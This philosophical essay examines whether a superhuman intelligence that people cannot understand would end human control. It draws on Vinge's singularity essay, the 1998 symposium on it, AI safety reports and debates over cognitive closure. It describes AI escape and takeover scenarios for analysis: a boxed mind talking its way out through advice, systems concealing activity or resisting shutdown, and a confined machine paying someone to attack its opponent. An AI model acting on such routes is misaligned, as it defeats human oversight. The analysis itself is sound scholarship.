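# Whether a Superhuman Intelligence Beyond Human Understanding Would Make Humans Irrelevant or End Their Control

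## What it means to be outstripped, ruled or made irrelevant

A superhuman intelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. None exists yet, though AI systems already outdo people in many fields. People fear that they would be unable to understand such a mind, and that it would end their control of the world. Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that the human era would end shortly after people created one, and the two fears have been linked ever since. But they are different fears, and even if people cannot understand a superior intelligence, it takes further argument to show that they cannot control it, that it rules them, or that they no longer matter.

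### How far above human

Writers set the bar for superhuman intelligence at different heights. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, sets one of the highest. It reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that beats large groups of human experts, not just single experts, on virtually all tasks. Such a system would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would perhaps be ten times faster. The comparison limits the experts to 2010 technology because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and match the system by using it to solve the problem. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, does not qualify, because it only plays Go.

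Genewein and colleagues stress that even this very capable system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since physics and the theory of computation constrain every reasoner.

They also consider, but drop, a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent once a large group of humans working alongside it adds nothing to what it can do alone. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition but think the name is misleading, because even if people could add no thinking of their own, they would still be needed to direct the system toward results that people find worthwhile. The definition is also unsuitable here because including obsolescence in the meaning of superintelligence would partly settle whether superintelligence makes humans irrelevant.

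### Four things people mean by "incomprehensible"

The word covers at least four conditions, and an argument can slide from one to another without anybody noticing.

An agent is unpredictable in its actions when an observer cannot predict its particular next moves. At least for things that are not minds, prediction and understanding can each exist without the other. Anyone can understand a fair die, but nobody can predict the next throw. Sailors used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides.

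Something is incomprehensible in practice when people could understand it in principle but it is too long, too fast or too complex to follow in the time they have. Genewein and colleagues mention a program of 500,000 lines that AI translated from one programming language into another in under two weeks. A competent programmer could understand any line of it, but would have had to read about 25 lines a minute, day and night, for two weeks to keep up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence, describes an economy that is incomprehensible in the same way, with markets too fast for human participants and AI-driven systems so complex that people could neither make informed economic decisions nor regulate effectively.

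Calling something incomprehensible in principle is a much stronger claim. It means that no human mind could grasp it with any amount of time, teaching and help, roughly as a cat could never grasp algebra. Philosophers dispute whether anything is incomprehensible to humans in this sense, and producing output quickly or in enormous amounts does not show that a system is.

Finally, a mind may be strange in its experience or its aims. Nobody knows what echolocation feels like to a bat, if it feels like anything, yet a naturalist can predict where the bats will be at dusk. Strange aims can also be easy to state. A man who devotes his life to collecting used bus tickets may baffle his neighbours, but they can still predict what he will want. Such strangeness is a reason for unease about a superior intelligence, but it does not by itself make that intelligence hard to predict.

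### Control over a system and control over outcomes

Most definitions of control in AI policy concern the ability to direct, correct or stop a particular system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by a large panel of experts, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it acts in unwanted ways.

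The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) goes a little further, placing the loss of control at the point where developers can no longer reliably "predict or steer" a system. On one reading, a system that nobody can predict is already out of control, even if its operators can still cut the power. Unpredictable systems are then uncontrollable by definition, and we learn nothing about what their operators can do by calling them uncontrollable.

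*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even people who write at length about losing control seldom say what control is, and proposes defining it as "the ability to set and get goals". The goals must be within plausible reach, they must not be bound to come about anyway, and whoever sets them must be able to achieve them reliably. The second condition means that nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, and the third means that nobody who plays fair controls a lottery, because they can't win it reliably. Control in this sense is control over outcomes, and it doesn't require command of every machine involved.

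Chin and colleagues name four conditions for it, which a heated office illustrates well enough.

1. Someone must be able to set goals, and to change them when they fail or stop being worth having. The occupants of the office choose 20°C. The thermostat does not.
2. There must be a working control loop: sensing, deciding, intervening, then sensing again to see what the intervention did. A thermostat with a broken thermometer fails here.
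3. The system needs requisite variety, a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to meet whatever disturbances the surroundings produce. A heater that copes with a mild winter and not with a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year.
4. The goals of the subsystems must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. An office thermostat is too simple to show this, so Chin and colleagues turn to a delivery company. Its drivers have purposes of their own, and the company has no stake in whether a driver also wants to learn the guitar. It needs their goals to fit its own only where the two meet, in parcels that arrive on time.

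A company can control its trucks by setting routes, pay and bonuses and leaving the driving to its drivers. Chin and colleagues give another example, a shepherd who uses a dog to move the flock where he wants it without commanding each sheep at each moment. On their account, nobody ever has absolute control. Control comes in degrees and at different levels, and it always belongs to someone in particular, so one group may have it in a situation where another has lost it.

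A shepherd must understand his sheep to some extent. Chin and colleagues adopt a result from the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, that a good decision-maker needs a good model of what it is trying to manipulate. That model has to cover only the features that matter for the goal, which may be much less than everything in the sheep's head. The hard part is working out how much it must cover when the flock is cleverer than the shepherd.

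People can have one kind of control without the other. A farmer who controls his fields but cannot cook goes hungry even after a good harvest. People can also lose control over outcomes without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts so swamped with AI-generated fake evidence that judges can no longer do their job, though nothing has taken it over from them. They observe that writers often assume that losing control of AI systems leads directly to losing influence over the world, when it is not always clear how that would happen.

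### Being ruled, and not mattering

An intelligence rules people if it decides the matters that they care about controlling themselves. People are irrelevant if what they do or want makes little difference to what happens. Neither condition implies the other. A tyrant's subjects are ruled but still relevant if he depends on their labour, and a species on an island that nobody powerful ever visits may be irrelevant without being ruled.

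In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three conditions that the word "disempowerment" can refer to. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. Power over others can be legitimate, as when a good basketball coach decides who trains and who plays, with the team's consent and for its benefit. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, which includes food, shelter, friends and a sense of purpose. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Of the three, domination is closest to being ruled, and disenfranchisement is closest to being made irrelevant.

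*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans stay numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful say in where civilisation goes. The permanence matters because, on this account, machines taking over even important human work is a disaster only if people also lose every realistic means of challenging and revising the arrangement.

Bales also distinguishes power over others from the power to do things. When one party has illegitimate power over another, someone always loses, but people can become more able to do things without anyone losing. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and influential, and everyone else gains too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns the ability to do things, because money, energy and computers help with almost any goal. It does not immediately follow that people end up with less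 power. Something has to connect the machine's gain to a human loss, such as competition for the same land, or a machine's use of its abilities to acquire power over people.

The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, such as hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. In passive loss, people stop exercising control. They hand over important decisions to AI systems, then either trust the results too much to check them or find the decisions "too opaque, complex, or fast" to oversee. Competition makes this worse because a firm or government that insists on checking everything may fall behind one that does not.

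Incomprehension is part of that description of passive loss, but it is not a condition for active loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which concentrates on active loss, lists three conditions: the system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. An opaque system might be harder to catch, but opacity alone meets none of these conditions. Bales makes a similar distinction. He notes in passing that AI might make the world too complex for people to understand and shape, and agrees that this would be a form of disempowerment, but his paper is about machines that seize power.

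### The inference in four steps

With the terms fixed, the route from incomprehension to the end of human control looks like this:

1. People cannot understand the intelligence.
2. People cannot predict what they cannot understand.
3. People cannot control what they cannot predict.
4. What people do not control rules them or makes them irrelevant.

Few writers set out all four steps this plainly. The title of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) lists the first three in order. In law, *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) asks whether the human legal order would remain sovereign over entities that reason and act at speeds and scales "far beyond our comprehension and capacities". That phrase combines two reasons for losing control that the four steps keep separate. Courts might fail to restrain such an entity because they could not comprehend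 it, or simply because it was stronger.

Anyone who grants all four steps must accept the conclusion, provided each word keeps its meaning from one step to the next. If the evidence for step 1 shows that people cannot follow a system's work in the time available, but step 2 is plausible only for a mind that humans could never understand, then the two steps cannot be combined. The meaning of "control" may shift in the same way, if step 3 concerns the ability to stop a machine and step 4 the ability to get what people want from the world.

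Everyday cases fill all four combinations of understanding and control. Control here means control over the thing itself.

| | People control it | People do not control it |
|---|---|---|
| People understand it | A bicycle | An avalanche, once it is moving |
| People do not understand it | A drug whose action nobody has explained | Plague in a medieval town |

The bicycle counts as understood because engineers understand it, though most riders could not say why it stays up. Understanding, like control, belongs to particular people. Doctors know from trials which doses of the drug help and which harm, and they can stop the treatment, all without knowing how the drug works. An avalanche is the opposite case. Physicists can explain why the snow gave way, but that does not help a skier beneath it, although a village that knows the slope can build somewhere else and so keep some control over the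 outcome. The four steps describe plague best. Medieval physicians blamed it on bad air and the planets, and they could not control its spread.

The drug is therefore a counterexample to the chain if the chain is meant as a rule about everything. A defender can answer that a drug has no aims, does not learn, and will not behave well during the trial in order to misbehave afterwards, so the rule should cover only agents, or only agents cleverer than the people trying to control them. This is a serious reply, but it changes the argument, because the danger now comes partly from the agent's aims and abilities rather than from incomprehension alone.

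Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps. Philosophical arguments about the limits of the human mind bear on whether people could understand such an intelligence (step 1). Mathematical results, experiments with unequal players and cases from 2026 bear on whether people can predict, check or control what they do not understand (steps 2 and 3). Theories of power and of economic life bear on what happens to people who lack control (step 4). Forecasts do not test any single step, because they record how likely people think the overall outcome is.

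## Vinge's argument and the 1998 debate about it

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

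Good's proviso makes control depend on whether the machine is docile. People would not need to understand how it thinks or work out how to control it, because the machine would tell them how. They would have to follow its instructions and have some reason to trust them, but patients already do this with a doctor's orders. If the machine were not docile, understanding it might not help.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, came to the subject through an idea for a sequel to "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), his story about a chimpanzee with a computer-boosted mind. He later recalled proposing a sequel about a human with the same advantage, and the editor John W. Campbell replying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. A novelist can portray a chess grandmaster by copying a real game, but has no such source for the thoughts of a mind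 that does not exist yet. According to *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's own list of his work, he first wrote about the Singularity in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983.

Ten years later, Vinge turned the novelist's problem into a claim about everyone's future. He wrote in the 1993 essay that science-fiction writers who extrapolate carefully from known technology increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". This is decent evidence that writers cannot foresee what a greater mind would invent, but it has little bearing on who would be in charge.

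### The essay, premise by premise

Vinge wrote the essay as a talk and not as a proof, but its argument rests on five premises.

1. Greater-than-human intelligence is technically possible, and soon. It might come from AI, from large computer networks, from close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain.
2. If people can create it, they will. Every advance in automation brings so large an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first.
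3. Greater intelligence will speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they try out ideas in their heads, and machines that run such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals.
4. Beyond that point human models of the world fail, and "a new reality rules".
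5. People could not keep such minds as tools, whether by locking them up or by building rules into them.

He concludes that the human era will end. The results might range from physical extinction to benign treatment of those who remain human.

Vinge does not always distinguish the fourth premise, incomprehension, from the fifth, loss of control. In one sentence, he describes the change as both a discarding of all the previous rules and "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he called the arrival of machines smarter than any human the end of the human era, then said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". But he gives separate reasons for the fifth premise, and they hardly depend on the fourth.

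Vinge argues that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Rabbits don't understand people, but they also can't open a locked hutch or organise against their owners, so even a rabbit that understood its owner perfectly would remain captive.

The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge answers with a thought experiment in which captors have locked you in your house with only a narrow channel of communication, and they think a million times more slowly than you do. In a year of your time, they do only as much thinking as you do in about half a minute. Vinge is sure that over some years you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

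The prisoner here has an ordinary human mind. If the captors match it in everything but speed, they could see through its advice given enough time, so the advice is at most beyond their understanding in practice. Even then, it does damage only because the prisoner wants to get out and the captors act on it. Captors who threw away every letter would be safe from bad advice but would gain nothing by keeping a prisoner.

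Vinge argues that built-in rules would fail because of competition. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted versions, and rivals would build those instead. This argument doesn't depend on the machine being beyond human understanding. It could also apply to fishing quotas, since a skipper who respects a strict quota lands less than one who ignores it.

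Vinge also describes a case in which failing to understand a superhuman intelligence does people no harm. If rules did work, a person might have a willing slave with a thousand times their abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. People would live in a universe they "never really understood, but filled with benevolent gods", which he calls a wonderful dream. He objects that competing builders would not keep to the rules, but he does not suggest that failing to understand the gods would spoil the dream.

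Human incomprehension matters more to Vinge's argument before a superhuman intelligence exists than after. Vinge says that people are the initiators and are free to set the initial conditions, but that, as with starting an avalanche, it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. People who cannot foresee where different initial conditions lead cannot choose well among them, so they would lose control over outcomes without any escape or struggle. This loss is a matter of degree, however, because a builder only needs to tell better initial conditions from worse ones, not foresee everything that follows.

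### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge calls the prisoner's kind of advantage weak superhumanity, which is a human-like mind run much faster. Strong superhumanity is a mind that is qualitatively better. To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He clearly thinks it would not, unless someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

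Strong superhumanity is hard to describe, but Vinge guesses that it would involve minds that communicate far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thinks such a world would not fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes separate, lasting minds with only limited communication between them.

The distinction matters because Vinge uses a different kind of mind to support each of his two claims. The prisoner who escapes from the house is only weakly superhuman, but Vinge thinks the best guesses about the world after the Singularity come from considering strongly superhuman minds. A strongly superhuman mind would presumably escape at least as easily because it is more capable, and its strangeness would add little. A weakly superhuman mind could end human control even if people understood it as well as they understand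 one another.

Vinge had hoped that what he called intelligence amplification, using computers to raise human abilities instead of building separate minds, would be a safer route. He thought it would probably be easier too, because human brains already embody solutions to the hardest problems. He believed a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He suggested projects such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, decision aids that the user guides as well as consults, and direct links between nerves and electronics.

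Vinge ended up unsure that amplifying human intelligence was any safer than building a superhuman machine. One of his readers pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one with a "kernel based on fang and talon". People without amplification might be ruled by people whose motives they recognised, so this danger does not depend on the rulers being beyond human understanding.

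### The 1998 symposium

The economist Robin Hanson wanted the idea to be properly examined, so he invited 34 people to comment on it for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Two weeks of open argument followed in September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists. Good was invited but was not one of the thirteen commenters.

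The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things: Verticality, meaning that technological development becomes extremely fast; Superintelligence, the creation of superhuman AI; and Unpredictability, a point beyond which people can predict nothing except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe in all three. Bostrom was not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold, even in a world with superhuman AI and very fast progress.

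Bostrom thought that some features of a world with superintelligence were already predictable. A superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and if several were competing, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. Above all, the world would come to reflect the values of whatever governed it, and the makers of a superintelligence could influence those values. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, and that this was implausible only because it is hard to see why anyone would build one.

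In Bostrom's park bench example, everyone could predict what the machine would do with the planet, but knowing this would not stop it. A machine could therefore rule humans without being beyond their understanding. Bostrom assumed that superintelligences or enhanced humans would govern the world after the Singularity, but he doubted that their rule would be unpredictable. His forecast does depend on knowing the machine's values, which he assumed would match those of its creators unless somebody made a serious mistake.

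Bostrom also pointed out that if people accepted Unpredictability, they would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because nobody could tell what any present action would lead to. The futurist Anders Sandberg similarly worried that declaring the future unpredictable ends the discussion and encourages a feeling of helplessness. People who believe they cannot understand what is coming may stop trying to influence it, and would then lose control even if the belief were false.

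The physicist Michael Nielsen put the question of rule at the centre. He took the *Wired* passage as his text and found that Vinge's view needed three separate hypotheses:

- **Dominant AI:** within a few decades AIs will emerge that dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered.
- **Incomprehensibility:** if that happens, people will not be able to make predictions beyond that point.
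- **Defeatist:** new technology will make possible anything that the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict.

Nielsen read Vinge as arguing that people will not understand a superhuman mind because it will dominate them, rather than the reverse. He rejected this inference, arguing that predicting something only means giving different futures different probabilities. Before the 1996 American election, nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a high probability. Nielsen also thought people could rule out some futures, such as any that depend on signalling faster than light, because physics and computation limit every reasoner.

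Nielsen thought it "highly questionable" that superintelligent machines would dominate humans, because very intelligent beings may have neither the inclination nor the capacity to run other people's lives. As an example, he noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President. In the alternative, which Nielsen called Limited AI, the machines might want to dominate some niche that people hardly occupy and leave people in charge of the rest. People might even harness the machines, as they have harnessed the *Penicillium* fungus. He compared this to humans and bacteria, which both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means.

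In his replies Vinge conceded much of this. He wrote that bacteria "really are undominated" and that one could even argue that they rule. He found it plausible that humans and superhumans could live in the same area, and that people might take the superhumans for another force of nature. He also thought a superintelligence might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where it could move data faster. But he added in brackets that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in human territory. This is a problem for Limited AI, because even if the greatest minds left for somewhere better, lesser ones still far above human level could compete for the land and electricity that people use.

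Sandberg described the conditions a technology would have to meet to give its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. It would have to be impossible to stop with any other technology, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration. The owner would have to be able to detect attempts to develop a rival and be far enough ahead to prevent them. The owner would also have to be clearly willing to use the technology for dominance, even if desperate groups might hit back irrationally. Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions, because the United States could not enforce worldwide control over their development. Sandberg thought superintelligence would probably not meet them either, since it would arrive amid earlier research, prototypes and competing groups.

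None of the conditions on Sandberg's list requires that other people fail to understand the technology. Their failure to understand it could help the owner, because it is hard to defend against something one does not understand, but it would not provide the lead over rivals, the surveillance or the willingness to dominate that the list requires. Sandberg was writing about people who own a technology, but the same conditions would apply to a machine acting on its own.

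The philosopher Max More thought the main obstacle to a sudden takeover was the slowness of the rest of the world. Even a very fast mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change anything drastically, it would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", although he allowed that physical change could come faster if advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrived first. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford similarly argued that minds that had gone beyond human view would still depend on everyone else for physical power.

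Vinge answered Benford that such beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially depend on those who stayed behind. He and his critics may simply have been thinking of different periods. While a superintelligence must buy electricity and hire people, people can gain leverage by withholding what it needs, but only if enough of them are willing to refuse. Suppliers can serve a customer without understanding it, and they seldom get a say in what it does with the goods.

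### What was left of the thesis

In his replies, Vinge reduced his thesis to two claims, that the creation of superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He noted that in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. The symposium's contributors instead mostly attacked the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson and Damien Sullivan, for example, argued that people could understand a great deal about greater minds.

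Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version of unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible, in which a superhuman might have a conscious part not much deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He thought the real dispute was now about timing, since most people would accept that the changes Vinge expected within a few years could happen over a billion.

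Vinge did not mention control in either of his two claims. In *Singularity*, his message to the list, Vinge (1998) added that the claims left the form of the post-human environment "not at all specified or restricted". The Singularity as he restated it could therefore leave people ruled, ignored or well looked after.

In his replies, Vinge wrote about danger mainly in terms of speed and rivalry. He thought a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" than a fast one. One of the few really deadly possibilities, in his view, was a fast transition during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. Each would spy on the other and take greater risks in the final hours. He thought understanding could help if the transition were slow. Thinking about what superhumans might be like would then become "a matter of life and death",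 and people would have time to use what they learned.

### Chimpanzees, goldfish and bacteria

Many contributors used animal comparisons in their arguments. In *Singularity*, a later message to the list, Vinge (1998) defended the word "singularity" against the milder "horizon" because he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports that Bostrom has since compared humans, who dominate the planet, with gorillas, which are close to annihilation.

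These comparisons show that a gap in intelligence can leave one species at the mercy of another, but not that incomprehension is the reason. Chimpanzees, goldfish and bacteria all fail to understand people, yet their fates differ widely. Chimpanzees are endangered, many goldfish live in bowls and have colours that breeders chose, and bacteria thrive almost everywhere, including inside people. If understanding humans protected a species, chimpanzees would be the safest of the three, since they can at least learn a keeper's habits. A species' fate seems to depend more on whether people want the same land, how quickly it multiplies and adapts, and whether people need it or are fond of it.

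In the open discussion, Hal Finney pointed out that lice, fleas and roaches have long thrived alongside people. If an insect has any model of humans, it covers little beyond food and danger, but that has been enough for these species to survive.

The comparison with bacteria is less reassuring than it seems, because although nobody dominates the whole kingdom, people kill vast numbers of individual bacteria whenever they disinfect a floor, and humans care about individuals. In a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies, Vinge explained why bacteria as a whole are so hard to defeat. They pass genes between very different types, so a defence against an antibiotic that arises in one place can spread to others. He suggested that superhuman minds might compete among themselves in a similar way, with the losers still contributing to later solutions. He hoped this model would replace the frightening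 analogy to how people treat "dumb animals", but it does not explain how ordinary humans would fare among such minds.

The comparisons also leave out that no animal built humans or chose what they would want, whereas the makers of a machine can choose its goals, test it and decide which version to release. In this respect they are more like dog breeders, who produced strong and mostly obedient animals without knowing how a dog's brain works. But dogs are not cleverer than their breeders, so this example shows only that selection can give control without understanding, and not that it would still do so with a superior mind.

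Good's intelligence explosion would also make the builders' advantage short-lived. People would design and select the first ultraintelligent machine, but machines would design its successors. After some generations of machines, people might have no more influence over the design of the newest ones than chimpanzees had over ours, unless each generation preserved what the first builders wanted. If Vinge is right about competition, the first builders may not select for docility.

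### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the thirteen commentators in the 1998 debate, divided thinking about the Singularity into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Ray Kurzweil and others) | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
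| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Improving on human intelligence will create a future that is different in kind | Only a mind at least as clever could know what a superhuman one would do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds that can improve intelligence create a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, and intelligence rises rapidly to far above human level |

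Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another but the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, a forecast for the year 2099 might assume that Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips, continues after superhuman AI arrives. The strong Event Horizon claim rules out any such forecast, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that progress would by then be much faster than Moore's law predicts.

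Yudkowsky did not make loss of control part of any school's claims. One could argue for it from the rapid growth in ability in the Intelligence Explosion alone, without the Event Horizon. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* also separates loss of control from unpredictability. It includes inherent unpredictability in its definition of the Singularity, and makes a further argument that matters will probably be "out of human hands" once superintelligent AI has emerged.

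Yudkowsky illustrated the strong Event Horizon claim with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict its moves, a person would have to play at its level. This unpredictability does not make Deep Blue incomprehensible in principle, because strong players can study a finished game and work out why a surprising move was good.

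## Whether a greater mind could be beyond human understanding in principle

In a passage that Max More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge says that the change he expected would be "unknowable in a different way" from earlier changes in technology. He liked to illustrate this by contrasting Mark Twain with a goldfish. Someone with a time machine could fetch Twain and explain the modern world to him, because he lacks only information, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish, which lacks something no teaching could supply. If people are to a superhuman intelligence as a goldfish is to people, they could not understand it even in principle.

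### Limits that come with having a brain

The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, regards it as a truism that human understanding has limits, at least for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects that whatever equips a mind to learn some things similarly prevents it from learning others. Rats cannot learn to run a maze that depends on prime numbers, however much they are trained, because they lack the concept. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. What counts as a mystery depends on the kind of creature, so a differently built intelligence might find human mysteries simple.

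In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn defined this kind of limit and named it cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never produce a concept of that property, and closed to a theory if they could never produce an understanding of it. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and a person things that a monkey cannot. Presumably no monkey will ever form the concept of an electron, but electrons are still real and not miraculous. McGinn allows that some things may likewise be closed to people but open to another type of mind.

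McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what its senses deliver, which is how David Hume thought human minds worked. Such a mind might notice that water freezes and wonder why, but it could never work out the answer because it could never think of an atom. McGinn believes people are in this position with consciousness. Introspection shows them their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain, and he thinks studying the brain from outside will not reveal the link either. Jerry Fodor wrote in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, in the London Review of Books, that on McGinn's view people are either not smart enough for the problem or smart in the wrong way.

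As McGinn acknowledges, the comparison with other species supports little more than the possibility of a limit to human understanding. He also accepts that a long record of failure proves little. John Locke concluded in the seventeenth century that humans would never attain the true science of matter, and McGinn grants that Locke now looks wrong.

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a scathing review of McGinn's book, Daniel Dennett (1991) agreed that some phenomena might defy human understanding forever, but he was not persuaded by the comparison with a monkey. A monkey cannot understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer, and it isn't even baffled, whereas people do understand the questions about consciousness. Dennett wanted an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely could not understand the answer, and he thought McGinn had only assumed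 that such creatures exist.

If Dennett is right about monkeys, though, people would not notice their own most serious limits. A superior mind might spend its time on questions no human has thought to ask, and people could not identify those questions from a list of famous unsolved problems.

Dennett argued, more hopefully, that people don't have to think with their brains alone. Without pencil and paper, he suggested, they could not even grasp long division. The greatest of these aids is language, and Chomsky himself holds that people can parse an infinite number of sentences, so Dennett asked why they could not understand the ones that state the solution to a mystery. Chomsky's answer to this kind of optimism is that an infinite range can still leave things out. English, for example, has infinitely many sentences, but none of them are Greek. People can also parse a sentence without understanding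 it, as a beginner might with a sentence from the middle of an advanced algebra textbook.

### The sketch of an air conditioner

According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an agent is strongly uncontainable, in Yudkowsky's sense, if it knows facts that people lack and can use them to form strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful. This definition is based on what the agent knows rather than how its brain is built, and "uncontainable" does not refer to whether people could lock the agent up.

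Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand why bringing in cold river water would help. If they were shown a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation or working model, they would have no reason to think it could cool anything, because the design depends on facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that nobody knew then.

The air conditioner example is the Mark Twain case. Eleventh-century people had much the same brains as their descendants, and with some schooling the householder could learn to repair the machine, so the example falls well short of cognitive closure. It may be more worrying for control, however, because it shows that a gap in knowledge is enough to make a plan unrecognisable. The householder can judge a running air conditioner by feeling the cold, without understanding how it works. But if the sketch were of a bomb, the householder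 would need to recognise the danger before building it.

How uncontainable an agent is depends on where it acts. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, since that person can play perfectly too. Arbital adds that this holds only while the player is confined to the game, because a machine that got onto the internet could pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

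### One threshold or many

In the 1998 debate, Hanson criticized the goldfish comparison for assuming that minds can be ranked on a scale and that none can understand another far above it. He thought that theories of language, logic and computation instead suggested a sharp division between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and far more restricted ones. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, whereas people have general language and can form abstract ideas about minds quite unlike their own. Hanson allowed that understanding the best new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain these to us. As an example, he pointed to how much people had learned about quantum computers after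 only a few years of serious work.

This is a good argument against the ladder. It is weaker as an argument that people have crossed the last threshold, because creatures below a further threshold might not suspect that it exists. Hanson's conclusion is also fairly modest. He argued that people could understand the general nature of a greater mind, much as a doctor understands what immune systems do without being able to say what a particular patient's is doing at a given moment.

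Hanson added that even if individuals can handle only so much complexity, humanity as a whole has no such limit, because groups already understand things that no one person does. Nobody knows how to make every part of an airliner, for example, but manufacturers still build them. They can divide the work because each engineer can rely on a short description of the neighbouring parts. A wing designer needs to know the engine's weight and thrust, but can ignore the metallurgy of its blades. If a superhuman plan could not be divided this way, because each part made sense only in light of all the others, adding more people would not help much.

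### Universal machines and universal explainers

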